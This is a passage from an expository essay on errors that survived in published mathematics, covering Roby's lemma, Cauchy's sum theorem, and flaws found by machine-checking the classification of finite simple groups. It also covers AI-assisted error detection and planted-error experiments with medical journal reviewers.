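Roby wanted to show that for any module *M*, which is like a vector space but with coefficients from a ring *R*, there is a universal algebra Γ(*M*) with such a structure. The algebra is easy to define, but it is hard to show that the divided powers exist, because the rules let us calculate them in several ways and the answers have to agree.

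Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, explain what went wrong in the proof of Roby's Lemma 8. Sometimes we want to replace the coefficients in *R* with coefficients from another ring *S*, an operation written *S* ⊗. Roby had shown in an earlier paper that we can do this before or after building the algebra:

*S* ⊗ Γ(*M*) ≅ Γ(*S* ⊗ *M*), where the algebra on the right has coefficients in *S*.

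In Lemma 8 he wrote *M* on the right instead of *S* ⊗ *M*. He then used this incorrect formula to transfer the divided powers from one algebra to another.

A small example shows that the omission matters. Let *R* be the real numbers, and let *S* and *M* both be the complex numbers. The degree-one part of Γ(*M*) is a copy of *M*. Since *M* has real dimension two, the left side has complex dimension two in degree one after the change of coefficients. The right side of Roby's version is only *M* itself in degree one, which has complex dimension one.

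Roby's formula was an unsupported premise that looked like a known result but differed from the theorem behind it. Premises of this kind also occur in proofs written by AI models. A reader would have had to compare the two formulas symbol by symbol to notice the difference, and had little reason to do so because Roby had proved the original theorem himself.

Later authors built on Roby's result. Pierre Berthelot used the universal algebra to develop crystalline cohomology. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) notes that divided powers are among the many tools in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández write that arithmetic geometers mostly treat these constructions as black boxes. This is understandable, since the full details take more than 100 pages.

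The mistake came to light only when Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London and his colleagues began to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which meant that someone had to check the proofs of results previously taken on trust. Antoine Chambert-Loir found it while working on the formalization, and New Scientist reported the discovery in December 2024 under the headline *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) lists the holes the project exposed in old mathematics among its unexpected consequences.

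Roby's main theorem is true, and the people who had relied on it did not have to withdraw anything. Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched an argument that avoids the mistake, in an appendix to a book on crystalline cohomology, and there is another published proof. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández formalized their own version in about 900 lines of Lean. At that stage it still assumed one of Roby's other propositions as an axiom, but Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so readers could see exactly what remained to be proved. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that Buzzard compiled the code himself.

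## Notation that hides a condition: Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions

Roby left out a symbol that his own earlier theorem contained. A proof can also go wrong without a copying error, when its notation doesn't show what a quantity depends on. A well-known example is in the *Cours d'analyse*, the textbook Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1821 to put calculus on firmer foundations. Students now learn one of its theorems, about sums of infinitely many functions, with an extra condition.

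No referee reviewed this theorem, so it is not a surviving error in the strict sense. Cauchy wrote the book for students at the École Polytechnique in Paris, but Sørensen (2010), in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel*, explains that the school never used it because of quarrels among the teachers. Its expert readers included the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel, quoted by Katz (2021) in *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours*, who recommended it to every analyst "who loves mathematical rigor". Even so, about 25 years passed before anyone published an analysis of the faulty step.

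### Cauchy's proof

A function is continuous if a small enough change in *x* changes its value by as little as we like, so that its graph has no jumps. The sum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. Cauchy claimed that this also holds for infinitely many. In his theorem, if the terms of a series are continuous functions of *x* near a value where the series converges, then the sum *s*(*x*) is also continuous near that value.

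Cauchy needed this theorem to prove one of the book's main results, the binomial theorem, which writes (1 + *x*)ᵐ as an infinite series. He could show that the series equals the power when *m* is a fraction. If both are continuous in *m*, they must also agree when *m* is irrational, and he relied on the new theorem for the continuity of the series.

The proof splits the series after *n* terms, so that *s* = *s*ₙ + *r*ₙ. The partial sum *s*ₙ is a finite sum of continuous functions, so it is continuous. The remainder *r*ₙ is as small as we like if *n* is large enough, because the series converges. If *x* changes by a small amount α, the partial sum changes very little, and the remainder is small both before and after, so *s* changes very little.

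The mistake is in "large enough". Convergence at *x* gives us an *n* that is large enough at *x*, and convergence at *x* + α gives us an *n* that is large enough there, but the two can be different. Cauchy wrote the remainder as *r*ₙ, without an *x*, so the formula doesn't show this. With the variable written out, the change in the sum is

*s*(*x* + α) − *s*(*x*) = [*s*ₙ(*x* + α) − *s*ₙ(*x*)] + *r*ₙ(*x* + α) − *r*ₙ(*x*).

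The proof needs the bracket and *r*ₙ(*x* + α) to be small for the same *n* and α. But to make the bracket small, we fix *n* and then choose α, while to make *r*ₙ(*x* + α) small, we fix α and then choose *n*.

### An example with numbers

Every term of the series *x* + (*x*² − *x*) + (*x*³ − *x*²) + … is continuous, and the first *n* terms add up to *x*ⁿ. For *x* between 0 and 1, *x*ⁿ shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, except at *x* = 1, where it is always 1. So the series converges at every point from 0 to 1, but its sum is 0 when *x* is less than 1 and jumps to 1 at *x* = 1.

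Below 1, the size of the remainder is *x*ⁿ. The number of terms needed to bring it under 0.01 depends heavily on *x*:

| *x* | Terms needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 |

Each time we move ten times closer to 1, we need about ten times as many terms. No single *n* works for every point, because for any *n*, *x*ⁿ is still close to 1 when *x* is close enough to 1.

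We can now follow Cauchy's proof as *x* moves from 1 to 0.999 and the sum drops from 1 to 0.

| *n* | Change in partial sum | Change in remainder | Change in sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | −0.043 | −0.957 | −1 |
| 459 | −0.368 | −0.632 | −1 |
| 4,603 | −0.990 | −0.010 | −1 |

With 44 terms, the partial sum barely changes, as the proof requires, but the remainder at 0.999 is large. With 4,603 terms, the remainder there is small, but the partial sum falls by almost 1. A smaller step, to 0.999999, keeps the partial sum steady, but the remainder after 4,603 terms then has size 0.995. As with Kempe's two swaps, either choice works alone, but making one undoes the other.

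### Two meanings of "convergent"

Mathematicians now distinguish two conditions, which differ only in the order of their quantifiers, the phrases "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃).

Pointwise convergence: ∀ε > 0 ∀*x* ∃*N* ∀*n* ≥ *N*: |*r*ₙ(*x*)| < ε

Uniform convergence: ∀ε > 0 ∃*N* ∀*x* ∀*n* ≥ *N*: |*r*ₙ(*x*)| < ε

In pointwise convergence we choose *N* after we know *x*, so each point can have its own *N*, whereas uniform convergence requires a single *N*, chosen first, that works for every *x*.

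Cauchy's proof is correct for uniform convergence. For any ε, we can choose *n* so that the remainder is smaller than ε at every point, and then choose α so small that the partial sum changes by less than ε. The whole sum then changes by less than 3ε, and since ε can be as small as we like, the sum is continuous. The example above converges uniformly between 0 and 0.99, where 459 terms keep the remainder below 0.01 at every point, but it does not converge uniformly all the way to 1.

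### Abel's exception, and his own mistake

In 1826 Abel wrote in a footnote that the theorem seemed to him to suffer exceptions. His example was

sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − …

Between −π and π this series sums to *x*/2, so just below π its sum is close to π/2. At π every term is 0, and so is the sum. Sørensen notes that the series also appears in Joseph Fourier's work and in a 1754 paper by Euler. A counterexample was thus in print long before the theorem. Abel did not say which step of Cauchy's proof was wrong, and his footnote attracted little attention in the 1820s and 1830s.

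Abel was writing his own proof of the binomial theorem and needed a replacement for Cauchy's result. He considered series of the form *v*₀(*x*) + *v*₁(*x*)α + *v*₂(*x*)α² + …, where each coefficient is a continuous function of *x*. He claimed that the sum is continuous in *x* if the series converges when we replace α with some larger number δ.

His proof controls the remainder with a quantity θ(*x*), the largest of certain sums of terms. θ(*x*) is finite at each point, but it can grow without limit as *x* approaches some value, and then no single cut-off works for all the points nearby. For example, let δ = 1 and α = ½, and let *v*ₘ(*x*) be zero except for a spike of height 2ᵐ at *x* = 1/*m*, narrow enough not to overlap the other spikes. At every *x* at most one term is nonzero, so the series converges for δ. In the sum for α, each spike has height 1 and the spikes approach *x* = 0, where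 the sum is 0, so the sum is not continuous there.

Unlike Cauchy, Abel wrote the *x* in θ(*x*) and still missed the dependence, so better notation does not guarantee that an author will notice one. The mathematician Ludwig Sylow later pointed out that the argument works if a single bound holds for all *x* in the neighbourhood. Abel's notebooks contain further attempts at the theorem, which Sørensen thinks have essentially the same problem. Even so, later mathematicians recognised Abel's paper as the first rigorous and general proof of the binomial theorem.

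### The hidden assumption

In his 1847 paper *Note über eine Eigenschaft der Reihen, welche discontinuirliche Functionen darstellen*, the German mathematician Philipp Ludwig Seidel looked for the faulty step in Cauchy's proof. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet had shown that series of sines and cosines can converge to functions with jumps, so Cauchy's theorem could not be true in general. Seidel concluded that the proof must rest on a hidden assumption. He wrote the remainders as *R*ₙ(*x*) and *R*ₙ(*x* + ε), where ε is the change in *x*, and asked how many terms it takes to make the remainder small for each ε. Cauchy's proof works if this number has a maximum, but fails if it grows without limit as ε shrinks. Seidel showed that a series must converge "arbitrarily slowly" near a jump.

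He also answered the objection that the series should diverge at the jump if the number of terms needed grows without limit as we approach it. The number can drop suddenly at the jump itself. In the example above, it passes 46,050 on the way to *x* = 1, but a single term is enough at *x* = 1.

Seidel left open whether a series can converge this slowly without its sum having a jump. The series with partial sums *x*ⁿ − *x*²ⁿ shows that it can, because the partial sums tend to 0 at every point from 0 to 1, but each of them reaches ¼ somewhere in that interval. Uniform convergence is therefore sufficient for the sum to be continuous, but not necessary. George Stokes published a similar investigation in England in the same year, independently of Seidel.

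Cauchy said nothing about the theorem for decades. In 1853, after remarks by French colleagues, he published a new version. It required that the sum of the terms from the *n*th up to any later one "always" becomes infinitely small when *n* is infinitely large. He tested this on a close relative of Abel's series,

sin *x* + ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* + …,

which jumps at *x* = 0. He set *x* = 1/*n* and added up the terms after the *n*th. For large *n* this sum is close to the area under the curve (sin *t*)/*t* from *t* = 1 onwards, which Cauchy gave as 0.6244… (it is actually 0.6247…). The remainder at 1/*n* therefore does not shrink towards zero, however large *n* is, so the series does not meet the new condition and is not a counterexample to the new theorem. Cauchy did not mention Abel.

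### Was the theorem false as Cauchy meant it?

So far *x* has been an ordinary real number, but Cauchy defined continuity in terms of infinitely small quantities, and historians disagree about what he meant by them. Katz describes two camps. One holds that an infinitesimal is a variable that tends to zero, and that Cauchy was an early practitioner of modern analysis. The other holds that infinitesimals are nonzero quantities smaller than any positive real number. In the second view, we can add them to ordinary numbers to get extra points, and ask whether a series converges there too.

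Requiring the series to converge at these extra points as well can save the theorem. If *n* is infinitely large and *x* = 1 − 1/*n*, then *x* is infinitely close to 1 and *x*ⁿ is about 1/*e*, or 0.37, just as 0.999 to the power 1,000 is 0.368. The remainder is not infinitely small at this point, so the series from the example doesn't converge everywhere in the enlarged sense. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues work through the mirror image of this example in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017). They argue that "always" in the 1853 version extends the condition to such points, which would explain why Cauchy tested his series at 1/*n*.

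The philosopher Imre Lakatos went further. He argued that Cauchy had a different idea of the number line and that the theorem as Cauchy intended it is true, according to *Cauchy sum theorem*, a page on the mathematics wiki nLab. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports the view of Abraham Robinson, who developed a rigorous modern theory of infinitesimals in the 1960s. He thought the 1821 theorem needs an additional assumption, such as uniform convergence, but the 1853 theorem is correct if its condition also covers infinitesimal points.

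Other historians interpret Cauchy with ordinary real numbers. Enrico Giusti takes "always" to mean that one *n* works for every *x*, as in the modern definition. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) calls this kind of interpretation untenable, because the modern definition needs two variables and Cauchy used only one. Judith Grabiner wrote that Cauchy did not distinguish pointwise from uniform convergence. She explained the difference by the order of the phrases "for every ε" and "for every *x*". Bascelli and colleagues point out that changing the order of two "for every" phrases has no effect. The difference depends on the position of "there is an *N*", which she had left out. An earlier book of hers does include such a phrase, though apparently about continuity.

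The infinitesimal interpretation has better support for the 1853 version of the theorem than for the 1821 version, which did not contain the word "always". Even if Cauchy had the stronger condition in mind in 1821, he did not write it down, and Abel, who admired the book, thought the theorem applied to a series for which it fails. The 1821 wording was therefore inadequate, whichever side is right about what Cauchy meant.

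### Three forms of notational error

Cauchy's symbol *r*ₙ does not show its dependence on *x*. The same problem can arise whenever an author chooses a constant or a "sufficiently large" number partway through a proof. If the choice depends on *x* and the symbol does not show it, the author can easily keep using the old value after *x* has changed. Each line may look correct on its own, because the error lies in the order of the choices.

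An author can also use one name for two objects. Abel wrote ω for any quantity that can be made as small as we like, and Sørensen rewrites Cauchy's proof in this notation to show the danger:

*s*ₙ(*x* + α) − *s*ₙ(*x*) = ω, *r*ₙ(*x* + α) = ω, *r*ₙ(*x*) = ω, therefore *s*(*x* + α) − *s*(*x*) = ω.

The letter stands for several different quantities, which hides the fact that making one small may make another large. Words can cause the same problem, as "convergent" did here and as conflicting definitions of a term have done in group theory.

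In other cases a sign or the direction of an inequality flips unnoticed. In his binomial paper, Abel took positive numbers ρₘ whose successive ratios approach a limit below 1, multiplied each by a number εₘ that does not exceed 1, and concluded that the resulting series converges. As written, the condition allows εₘ to be a large negative number. If ρₘ is 1/2ᵐ and εₘ is −4ᵐ, the terms are −2ᵐ and the series diverges. Abel's argument works if the absolute value |εₘ| does not exceed 1, so the error is local. A wrong sign can do more damage when the conclusion depends on it. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error.

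## Errors found by machine-checking the classification of finite simple groups

People found the errors described so far one at a time, often because they needed the result or were writing their own proof of it. These errors show what experts can miss, but not how often each kind of error occurs. Measuring that would require checking every step in a large refereed literature. The closest thing to such a check is the Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math finished in October 2026. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages.

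### The classification and its known gaps

A group is a collection of transformations in which we can combine any two and undo any one, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Some groups contain a normal subgroup, a smaller group that we can factor out, as we can divide 12 by 3. A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the one containing only the identity. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, as every whole number breaks down into primes.

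The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. It contains the cyclic groups of prime order, which work like a clock with a prime number of hours, and the alternating groups, which consist of half the permutations of five or more objects. It also contains sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, which come from geometry over finite number systems, and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Much of the difficulty is in proving that there are no others, which requires an enormous proof by cases.

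One of those cases was missing for more than two decades. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced that the proof was complete. But nobody had published a full treatment of the quasithin groups, which roughly resemble small matrix groups over number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript on them but never finished it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a two-volume proof. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later had to fill in another omitted case.

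The quasithin gap was a missing paper, so a referee would not have found it by checking every line of a single article.

### What Axiom found

According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof of the classification spans more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. An earlier human team took six years to formalize one part of the proof, Walter Feit and John Thompson's theorem that every finite simple group apart from the cyclic ones has an even number of elements.

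Most of the problems found in the published arguments were minor. Axiom mentions typographical errors, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses. Readers had been finding such errors by hand for years. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2022), Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 people by name for reporting errors in a book series presenting a newer version of the proof. The first correction replaces a wrong reference.

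*Corrections to the ATLAS of Finite Groups* lists small errors in the ATLAS, a standard reference work in this field. In one construction, a vector *e*ᵢ should have been 3*e*ᵢ. Another entry describes the Suzuki group Sz(8) using an "oval", a set of 65 points with coordinates *x*, *y*, *z* and *t*. Exactly one of these points has *t* = 0, but the definition left out the condition that *x* and *y* must also be 0 there. The same condition is missing from the entry for a larger Suzuki group 49 pages later. Specialists know what the oval looks like and would probably supply the condition without noticing it was missing.

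A dropped hypothesis can be just as easy to overlook. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of formalized algebra problems, includes a textbook exercise about an odd prime *p* and a positive whole number *n*. Students have to show that (1 + *p*) raised to the power *p*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*ⁿ, but that (1 + *p*) raised to the power *p*ⁿ⁻² does not. This holds for *p* = 3 and *n* = 2, since 4³ = 64 leaves remainder 1 on division by 9 and 4 does not. But when *n* = 1 the second exponent is 1/*p*, which is not a whole number, so the exercise needs *n* to be at least 2. The error affects only this intermediate step, because the exercise's final conclusion, about the smallest positive power of 1 + *p* that leaves remainder 1, is still true for *n* = 1.

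Axiom also lists 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that its team had to resolve. In the list of proof errors mentioned earlier, Bernstein credits the same project with counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. If the two counts cover the same problems, most of the deviations were false statements, not just inadequate proofs. The classification is still true, which supports Atiyah's comparison of a good theorem to a building, at least for a theorem that about a hundred specialists worked on for decades.

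### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most substantial deviation concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, whose 1986 proof relied on a false assertion. The theorem is part of a strategy that Richard Brauer promoted in 1954 for identifying a simple group from one of its parts. We first pick an involution, an element that undoes itself when applied twice, such as swapping two cards. We then find its centralizer, the set of all elements that can be combined with the involution in either order with the same result. The centralizer is a smaller group, and we can often identify the whole group from its structure.

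*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines *O*(*G*) as the largest normal subgroup of a group *G* that has an odd number of elements. *G* is unbalanced if, for some involution *t* in *G*, *O*(centralizer of *t*) does not lie inside *O*(*G*).

Shuffling cards gives examples of both kinds. Four cards have 24 permutations. The swap of cards 1 and 2 commutes with only four of them: doing nothing, the swap itself, the swap of cards 3 and 4, and both swaps together. These four form its centralizer, and a group of four elements has no subgroup with an odd number of elements except the identity alone. The only other kind of involution swaps two pairs, and its centralizer has eight elements, so the same applies and the group of all 24 permutations is balanced.

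With five cards, the swap of 1 and 2 commutes with 12 of the 120 permutations, because we can swap 1 and 2 or leave them in place, and rearrange cards 3, 4 and 5 in any of six ways. Doing nothing and the two rotations of those three cards form a normal subgroup of the centralizer with three elements, an odd number. The only normal subgroups of the whole group have 1, 60 and 120 elements, so *O*(*G*) contains only the identity. It therefore does not contain the three-element subgroup, and the group is unbalanced.

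The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups in which this happens, and the classification of finite simple groups depends on it. Cook reports that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof needed. Mathematicians had relied on that proof for forty years. The theorem itself is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes another way to prove it.

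No public record describes how the referees read the 1986 paper. As with the four-colour theorem, testing the theorem on examples could not have exposed the error. The false assertion was an intermediate step, so a reader could have found a counterexample only by testing that step separately.

### Errors in one source, and errors between sources

Two months before Axiom's announcement, Nie and colleagues described a Lean proof of several major components of the classification, including the Feit–Thompson theorem. At about 994,000 lines, their proof is much smaller than Axiom's, but they explain in more detail how sources go wrong. They distinguish four kinds of problem. The examples in the table are simpler than theirs.

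| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A statement is wrong | The exercise above, which needs *n* to be at least 2 |
| A step in a proof is wrong | The 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem |
| Two sources define the same object in different but equivalent ways | A prime has exactly two divisors, or it is a number above 1 that divides a product only if it divides one of the factors |
| Two sources use one name for different objects | D₈ is the 8 symmetries of a square in some books and the 16 symmetries of an octagon in others |

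Equivalent definitions are harmless once someone proves that they agree, but using the same name for two different groups is more dangerous. If one book proves a theorem about a group of 8 elements and another uses the same name for a group of 16, an author who cites both may treat them as one group. Neither book contains an error, and a referee of the author's work would have to look up both definitions to find the problem. OCB2's designer made a comparable mistake by combining two correct results whose conditions did not match.

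Nie and colleagues list errors in their sources that include hidden assumptions, missing hypotheses, an indexing error and an incorrect divisibility condition. Two of those sources contain mathematics that depends heavily on small conditions of this kind.

Bertram Huppert's textbook *Endliche Gruppen I* supplied more pages than any other source. Theorem 8.27 in its second chapter lists the subgroups of PSL(2, *q*), the group of transformations *x* → (*ax* + *b*)/(*cx* + *d*) with *ad* − *bc* = 1, where the numbers come from a system with *q* elements. If *c* = 0, the transformation reduces to *a*²*x* + *ab*, which can shift *x* by any amount but multiply it only by a square. When *q* is odd, half of the *q* − 1 nonzero numbers are squares, so the number of available multipliers must divide (*q* − 1)/2. If an author wrote *q* − 1 instead, the theorem would imply that PSL(2, 5) has a subgroup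 with 5 × 4 = 20 elements, when the correct number is 5 × 2 = 10. PSL(2, 5) has no subgroup with 20 elements, but the number looks plausible because the group has 60 elements and 20 divides 60.

Graham Higman's paper on Suzuki 2-groups is another of the sources. These are groups whose size is a power of 2, in which the order of multiplication matters and there are several involutions. They also need a symmetry that, when we repeat it, carries any involution to any other. To build one, take pairs of numbers from a system with *q* elements, where *q* is a power of 2, and multiply them by the rule

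(*a*, *b*) · (*c*, *d*) = (*a* + *c*, *b* + *d* + *ac*²).

Multiplying (*a*, *b*) by itself gives (0, *a*³), so the involutions are the pairs (0, *b*) with *b* not zero. For any nonzero number λ, replacing (*a*, *b*) with (λ*a*, λ³*b*) preserves the rule, so it is a symmetry. If *q* = 8, the seven nonzero numbers have seven different cubes, and these symmetries can carry any involution to any other. But if *q* = 4, every nonzero number has the cube 1, and the symmetries leave every involution where it is. The argument works only if 3 does not divide *q* − 1. An author who tried it with *q* = 8 and *q* = 32 would see it work both times and might never write down the condition.

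The project also shows how much a proof can depend on work outside the paper a referee is reading. Nie and colleagues started with 357 pages from three books. By following dependencies, the agents added 680 pages from twelve more works, almost two-thirds of the total. The longest chain of claims leading to the final theorem had 458 links, although half of the claims were at most two links from the bottom. A total of 6,016 other definitions and theorems directly used a single definition.

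An error in a definition that later results rely on affects far more than an error in a typical lemma, but readers may not find it first. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described receiving a counterexample to a lemma in a published paper. The lemma was false, but the section's main theorem did not need it. Earlier, the paper had incorrectly described a key definition on which all the later results relied. The person who sent the counterexample had missed this error, and apparently the referee had too.

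### A false theorem in physics

Formalization has only recently begun to expose serious errors. In *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, Chow (2020) recalled that there seemed to be no convincing examples in 2014, but thought there were some by 2020. There is now also an example in physics. Machine Herald's *Lean Theorem Prover Catches First Non-Trivial Error in a Physics Paper*, an AI-written news article, covers a widely cited 2006 paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, which adds a second Higgs field to the standard theory of particles. The model needs a stable potential, one whose energy cannot fall without limit as the fields vary. The 2006 paper gave a condition supposed to be necessary and sufficient for stability.

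Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath set out to add this result to a Lean library of physics, expecting the work to be routine. He found a potential that meets the condition but is unstable, so the condition is not sufficient and the main theorem is false. The authors acknowledged the error and said they would publish a correction. The error may not affect the common, simpler analyses that use only the fourth-power terms of the potential.

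A toy example (not Tooby-Smith's) shows how a stability test can look sufficient when it is not. If the energy is *y*⁴ − *xy*, its lowest value on the line *y* = *mx* is −1/(4*m*²) when *m* is positive, and 0 on every other line through the origin. The energy therefore has a lower bound along each line. But that bound is −25 at *m* = 0.1 and −2,500 at *m* = 0.01, and it keeps falling as *m* shrinks towards 0, so the energy has no lower bound overall. As in Cauchy's proof, a separate bound for each case does not provide one bound for them all. The fourth-power term alone, *y*⁴, never falls below 0.

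Results can also become false as people retell them. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* examines a theorem that neuroscientists cite to show that a learning process converges. The commonly retold version omits the assumption that certain quantities stay bounded, and without that assumption the process can diverge.

### Why the census gives no error rate

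The rate implied by Axiom's 34 deviations depends almost entirely on what we divide by. There is one deviation for about every 440 of the proof's 15,000 pages, one for about every 21 of the 715 papers and books listed on the project's website, or one for about every four of the 139 works used in the initial plan for the agents. The count also reflects Axiom's judgment of which deviations were noteworthy, and it excludes errors that occur only in the newer version of the classification proof, because Cureton and colleagues followed the first version.

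A formal proof also doesn't have to use everything in the papers it is based on. If a published lemma covers all values of *n* but the final theorem needs only values above 5, the agents can prove the narrower version and never encounter a mistake at *n* = 2. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found similar differences between Anthropic's proof and the papers behind it. Some of the proof's intermediate results cover only the special case it needs, and others use different definitions. None of the differences he investigated established an error in the literature. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out more generally that a successful Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct. Axiom's census can therefore confirm that particular errors exist, but it cannot show that the other passages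 are free of errors.

A newer Google DeepMind project has a clearer count of the papers checked, but the errors it reports are less certain. Its AI has rewritten thousands of separate papers, most of them recent, in Lean. Root.cz's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* gives the total as 25,031, while Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) gives 27,939. The AI reported refuting a key result in about 4% of the papers and made smaller remarks on about 75%. These are not confirmed error rates, because the AI may have misread a paper or overlooked a convention. Many of the papers are also preprints that no referee has approved.

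Some of the reported problems are in refereed work. According to Root.cz, one is in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*. Certain averages are supposed to approach 1, but in the AI's counterexample their real part stays at one half. The AI suggested a repair but found other problems in the same paper that it could not fix.

Another paper in the collection, from 2018, has a faulty step in the proof of one lemma. The AI reported the error and the paper's author has confirmed it. The lemma is true and the repair was easy. The author can only guess why the referees missed the error, but thinks they probably read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma.

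In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had an AI look at a smaller sample, a few dozen published papers in fields he knew, and checked every result. The AI reported mistakes in five papers. All five reports were correct, and some of the stated theorems had counterexamples. One mistake was in a proof in his own 2023 paper, and a co-author had noticed it a few months earlier. The share of papers with errors is lower than the third that Lamport counted in Bergman's reviews, but the AI may have missed some, and Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many.

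## Journal reviewers tested with planted errors

Castillo-Ramirez could not say how many mistakes his AI had overlooked. Experiments with planted errors measure miss rates directly. AI developers now test error-checking models this way, but the experiments below tested human reviewers at medical journals.

### Three trials at medical journals

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a manuscript about an invented clinical trial, claiming that propranolol relieved migraine better than a placebo, and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent it to all 262 of its reviewers, and 203 returned a review. On average, they reported about a third of the major errors. Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011) state in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* that 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the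 results failed to support the conclusions.

In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn published an experiment they had run at the BMJ (formerly the *British Medical Journal*). They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, to test whether reviewers would find more if they did not know who the authors were or if they had to sign their reports. Neither made a difference. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

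The largest of the three experiments was originally designed to test training for reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) used three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, a subject that reviewers from any medical specialty could follow. The team removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each report. About 600 BMJ reviewers agreed to take part, and they knew the papers were part of a study.

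*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They did even worse on the minor errors, finding an average of between 0.85 and 1.09 out of five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022).

| Trial | Reviews | Planted errors counted | Average miss rate |
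|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | about 66% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | about 75% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major | 66% to 71% |

Reviewers in the Schroter trial found slightly more major errors in the second paper than in the first, but this does not show that practice helped. Those who continued after the first paper had already found an average of 2.67 major errors in it, close to the later average of 2.71. The first paper's average was lower because it included reviewers who then dropped out, who had found only 2.11.

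### Reviewers who stop early

In all three trials, a miss means that the reviewer did not mention an error, so some reviewers may have noticed more than they wrote down. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, once described an experiment at the journal, with eight planted errors, as evidence that peer review does not work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a 2015 letter that she had reviewed the paper without knowing it was an experiment. She had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them, but heard nothing further. She was sure many others would have done the same.

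Smith answered that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong. But what she did was normal practice. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) tells reviewers who find a truly fatal flaw to stop there and say they have not reviewed the rest. Schroter and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they found enough to condemn the paper.

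Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper, but this cannot explain most of the misses. Reviewers who did not want to reject the paper had no such reason to stop, and they reported fewer errors. In Baxt's trial, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the ten major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. The BMJ reviewers showed the same pattern. Some of those who recommended rejection probably knew of further faults they did not report, so their measured miss rates are somewhat too high, but there is much less reason to doubt the rates for the others.

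Greenhalgh also objected that the BMJ treated reviewing as spotting errors, when a reviewer's real task is to judge the paper. The BMJ reviewers' verdicts were better than their lists of faults. Before any training, most of them correctly recommended rejecting the first paper. A journal does not need a complete list of faults if it only has to decide whether to publish.

But reviewers of these papers had many chances to find something wrong. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others. In a paper with nine such errors, the chance of noticing at least one is 95%. In a paper with only one, the chance is 29%, and three such reviewers working independently would all miss the error 36% of the time. The cases in the earlier sections are much more like a good paper with a single error that its conclusion depends on than like a paper with fourteen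 planted errors.

### Which errors reviewers notice

The BMJ reviewers noticed biased randomisation more often than any other error. Randomisation is biased if, for example, patients get one treatment on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays, because a doctor can influence who gets which by choosing the appointment. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Medical reviewers learn to look for this error. In the memory aid that Del Mar and Hoffmann recommend for judging trials, the first letter stands for "randomised".

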